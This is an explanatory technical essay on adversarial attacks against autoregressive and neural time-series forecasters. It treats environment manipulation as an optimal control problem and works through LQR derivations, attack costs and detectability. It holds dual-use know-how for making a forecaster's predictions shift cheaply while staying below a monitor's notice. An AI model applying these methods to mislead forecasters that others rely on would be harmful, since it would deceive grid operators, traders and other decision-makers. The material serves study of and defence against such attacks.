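# Attacks on predictors through their environment: a control-theoretic analysis

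## Predictors, environments and the places where an adversary can act

A predictor is a model that uses recent observations of a system to estimate what the system will do next. Utilities use predictors to forecast electricity demand, traders use them to forecast prices, and driverless cars use them to forecast what nearby people and vehicles will do. Decisions depend on these estimates, so an adversary may profit from changing them. The obvious ways to do this are to break into the model or falsify its data, but an adversary can also change the system being predicted. For example, a trader might buy gas today to push up the price, so that a rival's model forecasts a higher price next week. The rival's data are still correct, and the model works as intended.

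Engineers have long studied the timing of such interventions for other purposes. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time, such as a boiler or an aircraft. Its basic problem is to choose which inputs to apply, and when, so that the system goes where the operator wants with little effort. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2019) treat an adversary as the operator.

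### A world that moves by its own rule

The *environment* is the system whose future the predictor estimates. Its *state*, written $x_t$, consists of the numbers that describe it at time $t$ and that settle what happens next, chance aside. Choosing those numbers takes some care. The position of a rolling ball is not enough, because a ball at the same spot may be rolling left or right; position and velocity together are enough. The rule that carries one state to the next is the *dynamics*, written $f$. *Noise*, $w_t$, is the random disturbance that enters at each step, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ gives its typical size. The *push*, $u_t$, is what the adversary adds, and control theorists call it the control input. Chen and Zhu combine these in one line:

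$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; u_t + w_t).$$

The adversary's push $u_t$ is added to the noise, so the environment responds to a push of 0.1 exactly as it would to a chance disturbance of 0.1. The adversary chooses $u_t$ knowing the current state but not the noise still to come. Each state depends on the one before it, so the effect of a push may last for several steps, growing or shrinking over time.

The predictor does not appear in the equation. It takes input from the environment and outputs a number, which does not affect the environment. This is a simplification, since a widely followed price forecast can move the price, but it lets the adversary treat the environment and the predictor as two separate calculations.

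### Forecasting from past values

A predictor of a time series is usually called a forecaster, and the autoregressive model is among the simplest. An autoregressive forecaster of order $p$ takes the last $p$ values, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds a constant:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = c + \theta_1 x_t + \theta_2 x_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_p x_{t-p+1}.$$

Forecasting two steps ahead requires the value at $t+1$, which does not exist yet, so the forecaster uses its own prediction instead, and does the same for every later step. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives the example of a forecaster of order 2 with weights 0.5 and −0.6 and no constant. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Thursday's forecast uses Wednesday's forecast and Tuesday's value, giving 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2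 = −1. Friday's uses only the two earlier forecasts, giving 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74.

Two real values therefore determine the whole forecast, and anyone who changes them changes all of it. Alfeld and colleagues also point out that an observer who knows the three forecasts, Tuesday's value and the order of the model can use the recursion to work out both weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore does little to protect this kind of forecaster if its forecasts are published.

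If the forecaster uses the last $p$ values, the state in the control problem must include at least those $p$ values, even where fewer would determine the environment's next step. A forecast at any horizon is then a fixed function of the state, so the adversary can steer the forecast by steering the state.

### A one-number example

For a running example, take an environment whose state is a single number:

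$$x_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad \sigma = 0.1.$$

The forecaster that watches it has order 1 and a slightly wrong idea of the dynamics:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = 0.9 + 0.6\,x_t.$$

Without pushes, the state settles at 2, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If it starts elsewhere, its distance from 2 halves at every step, so 3 becomes 2.5, then 2.25. Noise makes the state vary around 2 over a long run, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.115. This is slightly more than $\sigma$ because half of each disturbance carries over to the next step.

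At a state of 2 the forecast is 0.9 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.1, which is 0.1 too high. The error grows further ahead. The forecast is 2.16 for two steps and 2.196 for three, and it approaches 2.25 while the environment stays around 2. So this forecaster errs even with no adversary present, as any model fitted to limited data will. Because of this mismatch, an adversary needs both equations, the first to calculate how a push changes the state and the second to calculate how the state changes the forecast.

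### Four places to act

Before a model makes a forecast, an event happens in the world, an instrument records it, and a data feed carries the record to the model. The model was fitted earlier to other records from the same source. An adversary can interfere at any of these points.

An adversary can interfere with the *training data* before the model is in use, corrupting the examples so that the model learns the wrong weights. In the running example, the adversary would get the forecaster's owner to fit values other than 0.9 and 0.6. This is called data poisoning, but the word "poisoning" also has a wider use. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) apply it both to altering data during training and to altering the data fed to a finished model.

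An *input attack* alters what a finished model receives. In the crude version, someone changes the *model's input* directly, for example by editing a spreadsheet or database row on its way to the model. An attack at the *sensor* is called a measurement attack, and a French case from April 2026 suggests how little equipment one might take. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that users of the betting platform Polymarket won twice that month on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris, and that the national weather agency, Météo-France, suspected interference with its sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Betting on those contracts was more than double the usual volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), and the agency complained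 to the airport police after its technicians had examined the data and inspected the station. The tampering is only alleged, and the bets were on the sensor's reading rather than on a model's forecast, but a forecasting model using that station's data would have received the same spikes.

The fourth place is the *environment*. In a *state attack* the adversary changes the thing being measured and leaves the sensor, the feed and the model alone. This differs from a measurement attack in whether the measured quantity really changes, not in whether the means are physical or digital. Warming the air around a thermometer is physical, but it is a measurement attack because the city stays as cool as before. A second thermometer across the airfield would reveal it. If the adversary somehow warmed the whole city, the second thermometer wouldn't help, because both would correctly show the higher temperature.

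Catalogues of attacks blur the line between state attacks and sensor attacks. For example, MITRE's ATLAS, a list of known techniques against AI systems, has an entry called *Physical Environment Access*, which covers adversaries who influence a model through the place where its data originate. The name would fit a state attack, but the entry describes altering data during collection, which is a sensor attack.

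The two cases also differ in their arithmetic. Suppose the state is 2 and there is no noise. One adversary pushes the environment once, by 0.5. Another leaves the environment alone and raises a single reading by 0.5.

| Time | State after a push | Forecast after a push | State with a false reading | Reading | Forecast from the false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
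| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 2.175 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |

The effect of the false reading is gone after one step, while the effect of the push halves at each step. To hold the forecast at 2.4, an adversary who falsifies readings must add 0.5 to every one. An adversary who pushes the state adds 0.5 at the start but only 0.25 at each later step, because the environment carries the other half forward. This persistence hinders an adversary who wants a brief spike, because ending the spike quickly takes a second, downward push.

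Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, has a large literature on state perturbations, which are input attacks despite their name. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a car approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead. One version of the attack deletes the pedestrian from the image that the car's software receives. Another feeds the software a consistent run of images in which the car has already crossed. In both cases the pedestrian is still there. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) states the assumption that the environment keeps evolving from its true state, so any harm comes from the agent's own bad choice of action. A state attack on the same car would need a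 real person to step toward or away from the kerb, in plain view of an accurate camera.

The difference matters most for defence. Sun and colleagues describe defences that try to reconstruct the true image from the false one, and Venkatesh and colleagues study a method that lists all the states the world could be in, given what the agent has observed. Both assume that the observation differs from the true state. In a state attack the observation is accurate, so a perfect reconstruction would return the image that the camera had already supplied.

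### How the adversary moved from the books to the world

The formal study of attacks on autoregressive forecasters began with the 2016 paper by Alfeld and colleagues, in which the adversary falsifies past records. The paper calls the forecaster Bob and the adversary Alice. Alice wants to bring Bob's forecasts close to a target series, and she does this by adding amounts of her choosing to the past values that his model uses. She sees all of those values before she chooses any of the amounts. The paper calls this "cooking the books", which fits a company that reports a quarter's figures after it ends.

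Some falsifications of this sort work very well. In one test, a forecaster of order 5, fitted to US natural gas prices from 2014, predicted prices for the next ten days. Alice wanted the forecast to show spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days. She could only raise the recorded prices, by no more than 0.1 in total, yet she produced both spikes nearly as well as the forecaster's weights allowed. A second adversary, who also could only raise prices, wanted two dips. He produced the later one but fell short on the earlier one.

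The paper's other examples fit less well with the idea of falsified records, because the attackers change what really happens. In one, a hacker uses a network of hijacked computers to send fake visits to a website and raise a forecast of its traffic. In another, the owner of a paper mill turns on heaters or cuts production to shift a forecast of electricity use. The mathematics nevertheless treats each change as an edit to one day's entry, so nothing the mill does on Monday affects Tuesday's figure.

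Alfeld and colleagues left to future work the adversary who must act day by day without knowing later values, and noted that such an adversary can do no better than one who chooses in hindsight. That holds as long as no alteration carries over to later days. When the environment has dynamics, an adversary acting day by day can outdo the falsifier. In the running example, with each alteration capped at 0.3, the falsifier can raise a reading from 2 to at most 2.3 and the forecast to at most 2.28. A state attacker who pushes by 0.3 at every step brings the state close to 2.6 and the forecast close to 2.46.

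The 2017 paper by Alfeld and colleagues covers Bob's defense and fixes the order of moves. Bob first announces his model and a defensive measure. Alice then studies both, along with the true data, before choosing her alteration. She still alters recorded values and knows all of them.

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) introduced control theory to this subject, proposing that the learner be treated as the system under control. In training-data poisoning, the state is the model's current weights, each training example is a control input, and the learning algorithm supplies the dynamics. Reward tampering fits the same scheme, with the learner's running estimates of what each action pays as the state and the adversary's additions to the rewards as the inputs. An attack on a trained image classifier also fits, though barely, since the dynamics only add the input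 (the change to the pixels) to the state (the image). Zhu concedes that control theorists have paid little attention to such one-step problems and may have few algorithms for them. The approach is more useful for sequences of actions in which early actions affect what later ones can do.

Chen and Zhu applied the same mathematics with the environment as the controlled system and the forecaster, its weights fixed, as an instrument that measures the environment's state. In the running example, the forecast is 0.9 + 0.6 times the state. The adversary now acts step by step, a case the 2016 paper left for later work, and each change it makes passes through the environment's dynamics before affecting a forecast. Their paper appeared online in February 2019 and in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in April 2020.

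Zhu had already acknowledged that stating a problem in the language of control does not make it easy to solve. In machine learning the dynamics are usually nonlinear and complicated, and the adversary may not know them. This matters less when the adversary attacks the environment instead of the learner, because many environments are close to linear over the relevant range. For linear environments, Chen and Zhu can use an exact solution, the linear quadratic regulator.

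Zhu's other two reservations apply fully here. The control view assumes that the costs of the adversary's actions add up step by step. A monitor that ignores two odd days and raises the alarm on the third violates that assumption, unless the state includes the count of odd days. The view also leaves out most of game theory. The forecaster in Chen and Zhu's problem keeps applying the same weights whatever happens, but in practice its owner may notice that something is wrong and change them.

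## Stating the attack: what the adversary can move, wants and pays

Calculating the optimal attack on a predictor requires stating what the adversary can change, which forecasts it wants, and how heavily its changes are penalized. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu specify these with six items, $(F, C, \{y^\dagger\}, \{Q\}, R, T)$, and a known starting state.

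| Item | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | How the environment moves and where a push enters | $x_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5x_t + u_t + w_t$ |
| $C$ | How the forecaster turns the state into forecasts | $0.9 + 0.6x_t$ |
| $y^\dagger$ | The target forecasts | 2.4 at every step |
| $Q$ | Which forecasts matter, and how much | Weight 1 on each next-step forecast |
| $R$ | The price of a push | $\lambda u_t^2$ |
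| $T$ | The last time that any forecast concerns | 10 |

An assessor can measure the first two items, which describe the system. The other four are judgements about the adversary. Chen and Zhu start this example at a state of 0 and aim for forecasts of 1. Starting at the resting value of 2 and aiming for 2.4 makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

### How one matrix gives every forecast

To write the forecaster as a matrix, Chen and Zhu stack the recent values into a vector with a 1 on top, $\mathbf{x}_t = (1, x_t, \dots, x_{t-p+1})^\top$. The 1 lets a matrix multiplication add the forecaster's constant. For a forecaster of order 2, the matrix is

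$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ c & \theta_1 & \theta_2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of $C$ keeps the 1, and the middle row calculates the next forecast. The bottom row moves the latest value down one place, and the oldest value drops out. $C\mathbf{x}_t$ is therefore the forecaster's prediction of the next vector. Multiplying by $C$ again treats that prediction as if it had been observed, which is how an autoregressive forecaster predicts two steps ahead. The second entry of $C^h\mathbf{x}_t$ is the $h$-step forecast.

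The earlier forecaster with weights 0.5 and −0.6 started from the vector (1, 2, 1). Repeated multiplication gives (1, 0.4, 2), (1, −1, 0.4) and (1, −0.74, −1). The second entries, 0.4, −1 and −0.74, are the same three forecasts as before.

In the running example, the state's weight in the $h$-step forecast is $0.6^h$, which is 0.6 one step ahead and 0.36 two steps ahead. An adversary who moved the state by 1 would move the nine-step forecast by only about 0.01.

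A linear environment has the same form, $\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = A\mathbf{x}_t + B(u_t + w_t)$. Here $A$ has the same structure as $C$ but holds the environment's true coefficients, and $B = (0, 1, 0, \dots, 0)^\top$. The zeros in $B$ mean that a push changes only the newest value, not past ones. If the environment and the forecaster depend on different numbers of past values, $\mathbf{x}_t$ holds the larger number, and the one that uses fewer gives the extra values zero weight.

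### The cost, and what the adversary knows when it pays

Let $\hat{x}_{t'|t}$ be the forecast made at time $t$ of the value at time $t'$, and $y^\dagger_{t'|t}$ the adversary's target for it. In its simplest form each matrix $Q$ contains a single nonzero number, a weight $\beta_{t'|t}$ between 0 and 1, and the attack cost is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \beta_{t'|t}\left(\hat{x}_{t'|t} - y^\dagger_{t'|t}\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}u_t^2\right].$$

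The first part measures how far the forecasts are from their targets, and the second is the push energy multiplied by a penalty weight. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over the noise. Forecasts made at time 0 don't appear, because they depend on the starting state, which the adversary cannot change. The last push, $u_{T-1}$, changes only $x_T$, which affects only forecasts beyond the horizon, so the adversary does best to set that push to zero.

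Suppose the adversary cares about next-step forecasts and $\lambda = 0.1$. If it does nothing, nine forecasts miss their target by 0.3 each, for a cost of 0.81, leaving noise aside. Holding every forecast at the target of 2.4 takes one push of 0.5 and eight of 0.25. The push energy is then 0.75, so the cost is $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$. The best attack has a cost of at most 0.075.

The formula also needs a statement of what the adversary knows. Chen and Zhu assume it knows $F$ and $C$. It also sees each state before it pushes, but not the coming noise, so a solution is a set of rules, $u_t = \varphi_t(\mathbf{x}_t)$, one for each time, instead of a list of pushes fixed in advance. An adversary with a fixed list keeps pushing by 0.25 regardless of the noise, and half of every disturbance carries over into the next state. The rule $u_t = 1.5 - 0.5x_t$ cancels that half, which lowers the average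 squared miss from 0.0048 to 0.0036 per forecast but uses slightly more push energy.

Full knowledge of $F$ and $C$ is a lot to grant, but an assessor who wants to know the worst case should start there.

### Which forecasts matter

The weights $\beta$ let an assessor describe quite different adversaries with the same formula. Chen and Zhu define three patterns:

- In the **"tomorrow"** pattern, $\beta_{t+1|t} = 1$ for every $t$ and all other weights are 0. This would suit someone who trades against a day-ahead forecast every day.
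- In the **"last day"** pattern, $\beta_{T|t} = 1$ for every $t$, so only forecasts of the final time count, whenever the forecaster makes them. Someone holding a contract that settles on a fixed date might want this.
- In the **"all predictions"** pattern, every weight is 1. It fits an adversary whose victim plans from the whole forecast curve.

Weights between 0 and 1 are for forecasts that matter somewhat to the adversary. Targets can also vary over time, so an adversary could aim for a dip on Thursday and leave the rest of the week alone.

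The choice affects how an assessor should read $\lambda$. With $T = 10$, the first two patterns each add up nine squared misses, while "all predictions" adds up 45. The same $\lambda$ would then make pushes look five times cheaper relative to the misses. To correct for this, Chen and Zhu set

$$\lambda = \frac{\tilde\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\beta_{t'|t}$$

and choose $\tilde\lambda$ instead. A $\tilde\lambda$ of 0.1 gives a $\lambda$ of 0.09 for "tomorrow" and "last day", and 0.45 for "all predictions".

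### How heavily to price a push

In their experiments, Chen and Zhu set $\tilde\lambda$ to values between 0.001 and 0.1. The running example uses a wider range, from 0.001 to 10, to show how the attack changes. Over a long horizon in the "tomorrow" pattern, $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ are nearly equal, and the adversary settles into a constant push $u$. This raises the state by $2u$ and the forecast by $1.2u$, so the adversary minimises $(0.3 - 1.2u)^2 + \lambda u^2$ at each step, which gives $u = 0.36/(1.44 + \lambda)$.

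| $\tilde\lambda$ | Constant push | Forecast | Share of the 0.3 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.250 | 2.400 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.248 | 2.398 | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.234 | 2.381 | 93.5% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 2.277 | 59.0% |
| 10 | 0.031 | 2.138 | 12.6% |

Raising $\lambda$, the penalty on the adversary's pushes, a hundredfold hardly changes the attack, but raising it another hundredfold nearly ends it. The change happens near $\lambda = 1.44$, the square of 1.2, which is how far a sustained push of 1 moves the forecast. Choosing $\lambda$ far below that value in effect assumes that pushes carry no penalty, and choosing it far above assumes that there is no attack. Since outsiders don't know the right $\lambda$, it is safer to report results for a range of values than for a single one.

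### Effort or visibility

Penalizing push energy makes sense if pushing takes effort. For example, a paper mill owner who runs heaters to raise a demand forecast has to pay for the electricity. Other adversaries can push with almost no effort and worry only about being noticed. For them the natural limit is on what a monitor would see, which may or may not be equivalent to penalizing push energy.

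In the running example, a limit on push energy is nearly a limit on detectability, if the monitor knows the dynamics. The monitor can subtract $1 + 0.5x_t$ from the next state, which leaves $u_t + w_t$. A push of 0.25 is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, so push energy divided by $\sigma^2$ is a reasonable measure of how much the attack stands out. A cruder monitor that checks only the level of the state would register 2.5 where 2 is normal, however small the pushes that kept it there. The two limits also differ when the noise varies, since a push that is obvious at night might be hidden by the noise in the afternoon.

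Experiments with input attacks show that the size of a change can be a poor guide to how easily it is detected. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a neural network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. The attacker sees only a recent stretch of data and uses the model's uncertainty to choose which time steps to alter, changing fewer than 10% of them. The paper compares this attacker with one that ignores uncertainty when choosing steps, under the same limits on the size of each change. With the simplest attack method and the smallest limit, the detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.369 against the unselective attacker and 0.165 against the selective one. With a stronger method, the scores were 0.581 and 0.018.

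Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report errors up to 2.42 times those under the unselective attack, counting only the attacked steps. They attack when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide and describe these as moments of high confidence, although a wide interval normally indicates low confidence. Some of the extra error may therefore come from choosing moments that were hard to forecast anyway.

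### One past value can have only one change

*Fre-CW* (2025) points out that most attack designs for forecasters come from research on images. An image classifier receives separate pictures, so an attacker can alter each one independently. A forecaster reads a window of recent values that slides forward one step at a time. If the window holds 96 values, Tuesday's noon reading appears in 96 successive windows. An attack designed separately for each window may give that single reading inconsistent values, raising it in one window and lowering it in the next.

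Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, turn this into a constraint. Let $\delta_{n,l}$ be the change to the $l$-th value in window $n$. Whenever position $l$ of window $n$ and position $j$ of window $i$ hold the value from the same time $t$, they require

$$\delta_{n,l} = \delta_{i,j} = p_t, \qquad |p_t| \le \epsilon\,|v_t|,$$

where $v_t$ is the true value. To find a good $p_t$, they calculate how the forecast error in each window responds to that value, add up the responses over all windows that contain it, and adjust $p_t$ accordingly. They repeat this ten times.

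Su and colleagues tested the method on electricity transformer readings, electricity consumption and road traffic, with four neural forecasters of different designs (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer). Each forecaster read 96 values and predicted the next 96, and the attacker could change a value by at most 10%. They compared the method with eight existing attacks. Those attacks produce conflicting values for the same time, so Su and colleagues picked one at random. The table gives the increase in mean squared error, averaged over the four forecasters, when the attacker knows the model.

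| Data | Best existing attack, made consistent | Su and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% |

In a further test, against TimesNet on the traffic data, the strongest existing attack raised the error by 105% when it could give each window its own version of the past. Su and colleagues' attack, which keeps the past consistent across windows, raised it by 15%. This is one forecaster on one dataset, but it suggests that an assessment that ignores the consistency constraint can overstate the danger about sevenfold.

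The attack still changes data and leaves the environment as it was. In a state attack, the constraint holds automatically, because a value enters the state once and every later window contains that same value. There is also a further tie between one change and the next. If $p_t$ is now the difference between the pushed and unpushed environment, the running example gives

$$p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t + u_t.$$

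A falsifier's changes have no such tie.

Su and colleagues also measure success differently, by the forecast's error against the true values, which their attack doesn't change. A state attack changes the true values as well. When the adversary holds the state at 2.5, the forecast is 2.4, so it misses by 0.1 on average, as much as before the attack but in the opposite direction. Forecast accuracy would therefore show no damage, so the cost function has to compare forecasts with the adversary's targets.

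### What attacks on a single window show

Recent forecasters include foundation models, trained on many kinds of time series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets by altering the input window. They limited both the share of values the attacker could change and the size of each change.

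An attacker with full access to TimesFM raised its error by 15 to 49 times its normal level, depending on the dataset, while the increase for UniTS was between 6% and 146%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker targets, much like $y^\dagger$, by stretching, flipping or tilting the original forecast or shifting a few of its points. Attacks that aimed to change the overall shape came closer to their targets than attacks that aimed to change a few points.

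These figures do not carry over to state attacks, because they assume an attacker who can rewrite many past values at once and need not keep each window consistent with the next. Two findings may still help an assessor. The models were most sensitive to the latest values in the window, which a state attacker reaches first. Longer windows improved accuracy without an attack but also gave the attacker more values to alter. When the attacker could change half the values, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 raised the error more than sevenfold, though a state attacker would need a long time to alter that many.

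### Errors that change the answer

A common mistake is to let the adversary know the future. If the adversary in the running example knew each $w_t$ in advance, it could cancel the noise and hold the forecast at exactly 2.4. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the cost would be about 0.00007 per step. The rule $u_t = 1.5 - 0.5x_t$, which uses only the current state, has a cost of about 0.0037, roughly fifty times as much. An assessor can make this mistake unknowingly by running an optimiser over a recorded series, which already contains the noise. The attack by Su and colleagues also relies on future information. Except for the earliest-starting windows, the change at time $t$ depends on windows that extend up to 95 steps past $t$, and on true outcomes up to 191 steps past it. The attack is consistent across windows, but nobody could calculate it in real time.

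A change of units can alter the adversary unnoticed. The price $\lambda$ converts squared pushes into squared forecast errors, so if the forecast is in dollars and the push in barrels of oil, $\lambda$ is in squared dollars per squared barrel. Someone who switches the forecast to cents must multiply $\lambda$ by 10,000 to describe the same adversary. Size limits have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues scale their limit by the variance of the input, which has squared units. The running example's state has a standard deviation of 0.115 and a variance of 0.0133, so a setting of 1 allows changes of about a ninth of a standard deviation. In units a hundred times smaller, the same setting allows more than eleven standard deviations. Standardising the data first avoids this, as does scaling the limit by the standard deviation. A percentage limit also depends on where the scale puts zero. Ten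 per cent of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but ten per cent of the same temperature in kelvin, 293 K, is about 29 degrees.

Squaring the pushes assumes that one large push is harder for the adversary than several small ones that add up to the same size. Ten pushes of 0.1 have a push energy of 0.1, while one push of 1 has an energy of 1. But an adversary who buys gas at a fixed price per unit would pay the same for both, and one who risks arrest each time they enter a building would much prefer the single push.

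Finally, an assessor can overlook whoever acts on the forecast. Suppose a grid operator responds to high forecasts by cutting demand, and lowers the state by half of any excess of the forecast over 2.1. The dynamics become $x_{t+1} = 1.6 + 0.2x_t + u_t + w_t$. Holding the state at 2.5 now takes a push of 0.4 per step instead of 0.25, and about two and a half times the energy. If the people reading the forecast are speculators who buy when it rises, the response might have the opposite sign. The dynamics are then $x_{t+1} = 0.4 + 0.8x_t + u_t + w_t$, and the attacker needs a push of only 0.1 and less than a sixth of the original energy, because the victims' own buying supplies the other 0.15.

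The operator's response also affects which target the adversary should choose. If the operator acts only when the forecast exceeds 2.3, a forecast of 2.31 is as useful to the adversary as 2.4, apart from a margin for noise, and takes about half the push energy. The quadratic cost cannot represent such a threshold, so the assessor has to identify the decision the adversary wants and set the target just past the threshold that triggers it.

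## Computing the cheapest attack when the environment is linear

An adversary choosing ten pushes faces ten linked decisions, because each push changes the state from which it makes the next. When the environment is linear and the costs are quadratic, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) finds the best pushes exactly by working backwards from the last decision. Stanford's *Linear quadratic regulator* (2009), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a traveller looking for the cheapest route from San Francisco to New York. If the traveller already knows the cheapest way to New York from Denver, Chicago and every other stopover, only the first flight remains to be chosen. The traveller adds the fare for each possible first flight to the lowest cost of continuing from where it lands, and picks the smallest total. The costs from the stopovers come from the same calculation, done one stop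 closer to New York.

In an attack, states take the place of airports. The *value function* $V_t(x)$ is the lowest expected cost that the adversary can achieve from time $t$ onward if the state is then $x$. A state can take infinitely many values, so we can't list the costs one by one as we can for airports. But with linear dynamics and squared costs, $V_t$ is always a quadratic, which a few numbers describe completely. In a nonlinear environment, $V_t$ is generally not quadratic, so this method no longer gives an exact solution.

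### Working backwards by hand

This example uses Chen and Zhu's starting state of 0 and target of 1, with the "tomorrow" pattern, a last time of 10 and $\lambda = 0.09$. The figures are new calculations, not results from their paper. Without an attack, the environment rises to 2 and the forecast to 2.1, so the adversary now has to push down. The forecast is $0.9 + 0.6x$, which misses the target by $0.6x - 0.1$.

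At time 10 no forecasts are left to count, so $V_{10}$ is zero for every state and the last push, $u_9$, is zero as before.

At time 9 one forecast remains, and the adversary can no longer change it. Hence

$$V_9(x) = (0.6x - 0.1)^2 = 0.36\,(x - 0.167)^2.$$

The first real decision comes at time 8. Without a push, the environment would move on average to $m = 1 + 0.5x$. With a push it moves to $m + u$, so the adversary minimises

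$$0.09\,u^2 + 0.36\,(m + u - 0.167)^2.$$

The first term is smallest with no push, and the second with a push that takes the state all the way to 0.167. Setting the derivative to zero gives the compromise,

$$u_8 = -\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.09}\,(m - 0.167) = -0.8\,(m - 0.167).$$

The push closes 80% of the gap between where the environment is heading and where the adversary wants it. Substituting this push back leaves a cost of $0.072\,(m - 0.167)^2$. Noise adds 0.0036 whatever the adversary does. Adding the miss at time 8 itself gives

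$$V_8(x) = 0.36\,(x - 0.167)^2 + 0.072\,(0.833 + 0.5x)^2 + 0.0036.$$

The sum of these two quadratics is also a quadratic, $0.378\,(x - 0.079)^2$ plus a constant. So the decision at time 7 has the same form as the one at time 8, with 0.378 in place of 0.36 and 0.079 in place of 0.167. Repeating this step back to time 0 gives every push.

| Push | Share of the gap it closes | State it aims for |
|---|---|---|
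| $u_9$ | None | None |
| $u_8$ | 80.0% | 0.167 |
| $u_7$ | 80.8% | 0.079 |
| $u_6$ | 80.8% | 0.070 |
| $u_5$ and earlier | 80.8% | 0.069 |

The attacker aims the earlier pushes below 0.167, the state that would give a perfect forecast. Half of any reduction carries over to the next step and reduces the pushing needed there, so aiming a little lower is worth the extra effort as long as a later step remains. The state never gets that low, because each push closes only about four-fifths of the gap.

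### The same step with matrices

A forecaster that uses several past values needs the stacked vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, but the argument is the same. For any pattern of targets, the squared misses of all the forecasts made at time $t$ add up to a quadratic in the state, $\mathbf{x}_t^\top M_t\,\mathbf{x}_t + g_t^\top \mathbf{x}_t$ plus a constant. If $c_h$ is the row of $C^h$ that gives the $h$-step forecast, written as a column, then

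$$M_t = \sum_{h}\beta_{t+h|t}\,c_h c_h^\top, \qquad g_t = -2\sum_{h}\beta_{t+h|t}\,y^\dagger_{t+h|t}\,c_h.$$

An adversary who cares about nine forecasts faces no harder a problem than one who cares about a single forecast, because each problem reduces to one matrix and one vector per time step.

Now suppose that the value function at time $t+1$ is $\mathbf{x}^\top P_{t+1}\mathbf{x} + q_{t+1}^\top\mathbf{x} + r_{t+1}$. The next state is $A\mathbf{x}_t + B(u_t + w_t)$. Putting this into the value function, adding $\lambda u_t^2$ and averaging over the noise gives a quadratic in the single number $u_t$:

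$$(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B)\,u_t^2 + (2B^\top P_{t+1}A\,\mathbf{x}_t + B^\top q_{t+1})\,u_t + \text{terms without } u_t.$$

Its minimum is at

$$u_t = -\frac{2B^\top P_{t+1}A\,\mathbf{x}_t + B^\top q_{t+1}}{2\,(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B)}.$$

The best push is thus a fixed number plus a weighted sum of the recent values. Substituting it back shows that the value function at time $t$ is again quadratic, with

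$$P_t = M_t + A^\top P_{t+1}A - \frac{A^\top P_{t+1}B\,B^\top P_{t+1}A}{\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B},$$

$$q_t = g_t + A^\top q_{t+1} - \frac{A^\top P_{t+1}B\,B^\top q_{t+1}}{\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B}.$$

In each line, the first term comes from the current forecasts, the second carries the later costs back one step, and the third is the effect of pushing. The recursion starts from $P_T = 0$ and $q_T = 0$, so the formula correctly gives $u_{T-1} = 0$.

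The noise contributes $\sigma^2 B^\top P_{t+1}B$, which does not contain $u_t$, so more noise raises the attack's expected cost without changing the adversary's rule for choosing $u_t$. In the running example, noise adds about 0.03 to the expected cost over the whole attack. The rule stays the same because the noise is additive. If larger pushes brought larger disturbances, the adversary would have a reason to push more gently.

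Anyone programming the attack from *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* should take $P_t$ from the derivation in the appendix, because the formula in the main text has an $A$ in the wrong place. The appendix has a slip of its own in the constant $r_t$, whose last term should have a minus sign:

$$r_t = r_{t+1} + \sigma^2 B^\top P_{t+1}B - \frac{(B^\top q_{t+1})^2}{4\,(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B)} + \text{the constant from the misses}.$$

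That slip would spoil the predicted cost but not the pushes.

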